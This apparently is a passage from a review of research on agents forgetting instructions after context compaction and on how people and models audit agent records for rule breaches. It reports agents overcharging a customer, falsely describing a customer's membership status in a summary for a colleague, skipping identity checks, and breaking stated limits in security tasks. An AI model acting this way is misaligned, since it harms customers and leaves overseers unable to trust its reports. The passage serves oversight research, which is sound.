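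Compacting earlier doesn't clearly help. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% for a history of 10,000 tokens, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model and prompt at 100,000. But covering 100,000 tokens in steps of 10,000 takes about ten compactions. If each keeps a rule with probability 0.9, the rule survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, about the same as with a single compaction at 100,000 tokens.

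The more effective fixes store constraints separately so that no model rewrites them. When the rules are known beforehand, the scaffold can reinsert them after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. This method doesn't help with an instruction the user adds halfway through a session, unless something recognizes it as a rule.

Wang and colleagues give this job to a small language model, which reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to a list. The scaffold then attaches the list to every summary. This kept 90 to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history, and the main model complied with 93 to 96%. Reading the user messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. The small model was least reliable at finding constraints on actions, which include instructions to wait for approval. It found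 88% of these. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened.

Zerhoudi and colleagues use a classifier to sort everything in the agent's memory by type. Their method keeps safety rules and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces records of past events to placeholders. It preserved 96% of the safety rules over five rounds, but this figure excludes rules that the classifier missed. A standard classifier recognized only 62% of rules phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin." One that checks whether deleting a sentence could make some action unsafe recognized 90%.

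Protecting the rules leaves less room for everything else. When Zerhoudi and colleagues halved the length of the instructions, about half of the facts and preferences disappeared. If the rules alone exceed the limit, the method reports that it can't produce a safe summary, and someone has to allow more space or divide the task.

Another option is to save the full history to a file before each compaction. Salle and colleagues found that this did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether it helped preserve rules. It would probably work better for a forgotten number than for a forgotten prohibition, because an agent that needs a number knows to look for it. A full copy is still useful for checking a summary. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* compares each summary entry with the record and removes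 unsupported ones, which could catch a false approval but can't restore a missing rule.

An agent also has to update its list of rules as the conversation continues. Ann might tell her agent on day 5 not to contact Ben without asking her, and on day 20 allow it to send one reminder. The agent then needs to know that she has given permission, what it covers and whether the agent has already used it. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds constraints but has no separate step for removing or updating them. A small state machine like the one for the loan would track the permission better, with states for "must ask", "may send one reminder" and "reminder sent".

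The scaffold can enforce some rules. In the inbox experiment, the deletion tool worked without approval, so compliance depended on the agent remembering its instruction. A tool that requires the user's confirmation before deleting an email would still work after the agent had forgotten the instruction, but the user would have to confirm more often, and somebody would have to build the check. Such a check is easy to build for deletions and outgoing messages, but much harder for an instruction such as "read each email carefully before suggesting anything".

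## Summaries that reviewers read of what an agent did

An agent that has lost an instruction may still finish its task, so someone has to check afterwards whether it followed the instruction. For example, Ann's loan agent must never contact Ben without asking her. A reviewer of a month of its work could look at the final state (balances and open debts), a list of its actions, a written summary, or the full record of every message, tool call and result. The table shows which breaches a reviewer can find using three of these.

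| Rule for Ann's agent | Final state | List of actions | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben must end up owing nothing | yes | usually | yes |
| Never email Ben's employer | no | yes | yes |
| Never contact Ben without asking Ann | no | only if it includes Ann's replies | yes |
| Never tell Ben a wrong amount | no | no | yes |

A written summary has no column because what it reveals depends on what the writer kept.

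All four views are summary maps, and the full record has the smallest fibres. A reader could work out the final state and the list of actions from the full record, so a perfect reader would never judge worse with it than with a shorter view. Real readers skim and overlook things, so we need experiments to find out which view serves them best.

Skipped steps are especially easy to miss. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who scores only an agent's output can't see that it failed to check for consent. A reviewer who reads a list of the agent's actions can notice the gap only if they know that a consent check should be there.

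### Violations behind successful outcomes

Many tests of AI agents score mainly the final state. One of them, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop and compares the final database with the expected one. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on it and examined how the agents had reached their results. They used four consistency checks:

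| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | the agent's actions with the rules | changing a flight's destination, which the airline forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | what the agent tells the customer about the rules with the actual rules | inventing a 48-hour free cancellation period |
| Execution consistency | what the agent says it does with what it does | agreeing to transfer the customer to a colleague, then not doing so |
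| Data faithfulness | the facts the agent gives with the data it retrieved | giving a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight at 11 p.m. |

A run then counted as a success only if it passed all four checks and two more, on whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the credited successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. On the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Mistral had ranked above Kimi on final states but ranked below it once the checks were included.

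In one of the airline runs, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent charged $209. The run got full marks because the customer was supposed to end up with the upgrade, and the database doesn't record the price the customer agreed to.

In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still called the customer a Gold member in the summary it wrote for a human colleague. The agent correctly left the database unchanged, so this run also counted as a success. A colleague who relied on the summary might have paid compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to.

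The percentages need some caution. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models being judged. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it flagged and confirmed about 95% of them, which is good evidence that it raised few false alarms but doesn't show how many violations it missed. The six checks also carry equal weight, so an incomplete explanation of a rule disqualifies a run just as an overcharge does.

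The benchmark has flaws of its own. In one flagged run, the simulated customer confirmed a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. If the agent had made it, the benchmark would have marked the run as a failure, because its designers hadn't considered that a new booking might be a legitimate solution.

Scoring outcomes can also miss violations in runs that fail. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks with stated limits on what they could do. A mechanical check of the agents' output proved a violation in 227 of 1,440 runs, and a model that read the full records flagged another 331. In a blinded audit, an expert agreed with 72% of the sampled flags from the model and found no violations in the sampled unflagged runs. If the same share holds overall, about 240 of the 331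 were real, and the mechanical check missed roughly half of all runs with violations. The tasks could be completed only by breaking the limits, so the counts are weak evidence of how often agents break limits in ordinary work.

### Minor and serious breaches

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check each run against them. The paper applies it to runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a perfect outcome score in 58 runs, but 48 of these (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. A count of violations can be misleading if it mixes trivial breaches with dangerous ones.

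Many of the violations were minor. In 449 of the 723 violations across all of the model's runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In one run, the agent broke a rule against subjective comments by telling a customer that her itinerary now made more sense.

AgentPex also marked that agent down for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted from the task and that the agent never saw. Skipping it was therefore not disobedience, although checking that a cancellation has gone through is sensible.

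Another model, o4-mini, never combined a message with a tool call. It scored 81 out of 100 for following the required workflow, compared with 59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it was the only model that skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account, and it did so seven times. A company choosing between the two by workflow score would pick o4-mini, even though skipping that check could let a stranger change someone's booking.

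A reviewer has to know a rule's purpose to judge how serious a breach is. An identity check protects customers from people posing as them. A rule that the agent must use a calculator protects customers from wrong sums, so breaking it does no harm if the sum is right, although someone has to redo the sum to find out. When the procedure makes the result fair, as in a lottery, a skipped step can matter even if nobody seems worse off.

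Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive an alert for every small deviation will start to ignore the alerts. They also note that their tool can penalize one mistake several times, because the same instruction may appear in two sets of rules. A useful report would therefore group alerts about the same mistake and list serious breaches first.

### People who check an agent's work

Keeping the full record doesn't help if reviewers can't find the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft on how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The researchers asked participants to decide whether the agent's result was correct,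 but not to look for broken rules, so the studies are only indirect evidence about process values.

In the first study, participants used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed the estimate. Many participants found the display long and repetitive, but even a short entry could mislead. One participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two of them.

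The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

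Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can correctly show that an agent looked up a price and multiplied it by four, but leave out that the agent looked up the wrong price.

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the standard display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

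| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the standard display. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface. With so few participants, these results are tentative. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

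Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got one too. Reviewers would need to know whether a mark stands for an independent check or only repeats what the agent reported.

### A record written before the rules are known

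In another study, the reviewers were models, and they did better with a shorter record. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, had a small language model turn the full record of each agent run into a *ledger*, a chronological account of every action with its target, amount and outcome. The model wrote the ledger without being told which rules would be checked later, and was instructed to record facts without giving a verdict. The same model then rated how suspicious the run was on a scale from 1 to 10, given only one rule and the ledger. For comparison, it also rated each run from the full record.

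The researchers scored the ratings by the probability that a random run that broke the rule was rated higher than a random run that didn't, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Four of the rules required the reader to combine several facts. One forbade sending email to anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned, and another limited total payments to $100. On these four rules, the small model scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full record. A larger model scored only 0.713 with the full record. Most of the small model's gain came from the email rule, where it scored 0.840 with the ledger and 0.591 without it. On each of the other three rules, its two scores differed by at most about 0.04.

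The ledger seems to help mainly because its writer has already picked out the actions. When the model had to list the relevant actions in the full record before deciding, the ledger no longer had a clear advantage. But a model that works this way has to go through the whole record again for every new rule.

Checking one rule against a full record took about 30,000 tokens. Writing a ledger took about 32,000, and each check after that took about 2,100. For eight rules, the ledger method therefore used

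32,000 + 8 × 2,100 ≈ 49,000 tokens,

about a fifth of the 240,000 needed for rereading. For a single rule, rereading is cheaper. In a test with ten rules that were all available at once, a model that checked them in one reading was about as accurate as with the ledger, at a similar cost. The method therefore suits organizations that keep their records and expect to add rules later.

The ledger did worse than the full record in two tests:

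| What the reader had to judge | Ledger | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Computer use with long file contents and command outputs | 0.770 | 0.896 |
| Rules about what a message contained | 0.559 | 0.685 |

The computer-use records consisted mostly of file contents and command outputs, and the evidence of a violation might be a single line in them. The researchers looked at twenty violations that the model caught when it read the full record but missed when it read the ledger. The ledger lacked the evidence in eight cases, and the model overlooked evidence that was in the ledger in six. The other six had different or unclear causes.

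One rule about messages forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else. An entry such as "sent an email to the clinic" doesn't show whether the email contained any. With the ledger, the model gave the lowest possible suspicion rating to 36 of the 43 runs that broke this rule.

Ledgers also failed when they didn't identify who had acted. In a set of tasks for a telephone company, customers could change some settings themselves, and one rule forbade the agent to turn on roaming. In 14 runs that complied with this rule, the ledger mentioned a change to roaming without making clear that the customer had made it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these runs, but none of the other 247 that complied.

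### Why some summaries help and others mislead

The Microsoft studies found that summaries can mislead people, while the ledger study found that a summary can help a model. The studies differ in who was judging and what they judged, but further results from the ledger study suggest that the findings are compatible.

On rules about a single action, the model scored 0.882 with the ledger and 0.881 with the full record, but only 0.743 with a concise summary of what the user had asked for and what the agent had done. Like the flowchart that misled people, the concise summary gives a general idea of the process but drops details that the verdict may depend on.

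Extra length can also make a summary harder to use. When Nagarajan and colleagues added a full log of actions and results after the ledger, the score on rules that combine several facts fell from 0.777 to 0.691. The reader still had everything in the ledger, so a perfect reader would have scored at least as well. With the log first and the ledger last, the score was 0.740. Some people who used the long standard display in the first Microsoft study also had trouble finding what mattered.

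Shortening a record removes some facts and makes the rest easier to find. Which effect is larger depends on the rule for what to keep. For the aquarium task, a ledger entry that read "looked up ticket prices and calculated the savings" would have been as misleading as a flowchart, while "found no youth price and used an estimate" would have revealed the error in one line.

A program can make an even shorter record by listing each tool call with its addresses, amounts and dates. On customer-service rules about a single action, the small model scored 0.963 with this list and 0.938 with the ledger. The comparison somewhat favored the list, because the program could read tool-call details that were missing from half of the records given to the other methods. On customer-service rules that combine several facts, the model scored 0.496 with the list, which is no better than guessing.

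### What a reviewable record needs

Nobody can guarantee that a record will be enough to judge whether an agent followed rules that don't exist yet, but rules about conduct often depend on the same few kinds of fact. Each row of the table describes two histories that a reviewer couldn't tell apart if the record lacked the item in that row.

| Item in the record | Acceptable history | Breach |
|---|---|---|
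| Actor | Ann writes to Ben | her agent writes to Ben without asking her |
| Action | the agent drafts a reminder | the agent sends it without asking |
| Object | the agent emails Ann about the debt | the agent emails Ben's employer about it |
| Amount | the agent asks Ben for 100 | the agent asks Ben for 150 |
| Order | Ann gives permission, then the agent writes | the agent writes, then Ann gives permission |
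| Authorization | Ann agrees to a reminder | Ann refuses, and the agent sends it anyway |
| Link to the raw record | the reminder is polite | the reminder contains a threat |

A short extract from such a record might look like this, with the entries in order:

| | Actor | Action | Object | Amount | Authorization | Raw record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | asked to send one reminder | Ann | 100 | not needed | message 14 |
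| 2 | Ann | agreed to one reminder | agent | 100 | her own decision | message 15 |
| 3 | agent | sent a reminder | Ben | 100 | entry 2 | message 17 |
| 4 | agent | sent a reminder | Ben | 100 | none found | message 31 |

Entry 4 is a breach because Ann agreed to only one reminder. A summary such as "With Ann's permission, the agent reminded Ben about the 100" is true of entry 3 but would hide the breach.

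The authorization entry has to include what the person agreed to. In the airline upgrade case, "the customer approved the upgrade" is true whether the agent charged $69 or $209. In another run that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer asked for a refund in the form of a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent sent the refund to a gift card without checking again with the customer, who had approved the refund but not to that card.

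A summary also has to keep each fact with the action it describes. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a version of the ledger that sorted facts under fixed headings. In one case, this version reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on. In an audit of 611 actions that had a recipient, amount or file, it kept that detail with the action 30% of the time, compared with 71% for the chronological ledger. Even the chronological ledger still left many gaps.

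A program can copy the action, object, amount and order from the tool log, and the actor too if the log identifies who made each call. Deciding whether a message counts as permission takes interpretation, so a model or a person has to fill in that column, preferably by quoting the words that gave permission. The agent under review is a poor choice for filling it in, as the false Gold membership shows. The record should also list what the agent looked for and failed to find. Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for this, and it would have revealed that the ticket price was an estimate.

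Links keep the record short while letting reviewers check the details. If Ann later wants to know whether her agent was rude to Ben, the reviewer can open messages 17 and 31 instead of reading a month of correspondence. This works only if somebody keeps the raw record. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping it because every later check will miss any fact left out of the ledger, and they want a person to read it before making any decision with serious consequences. They add that ledgers contain personal data and need the same access controls as the originals.

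Missing entries have no links to follow, so a reviewer has to find them by reading randomly chosen stretches of the raw record and checking whether every action in them appears in the ledger.
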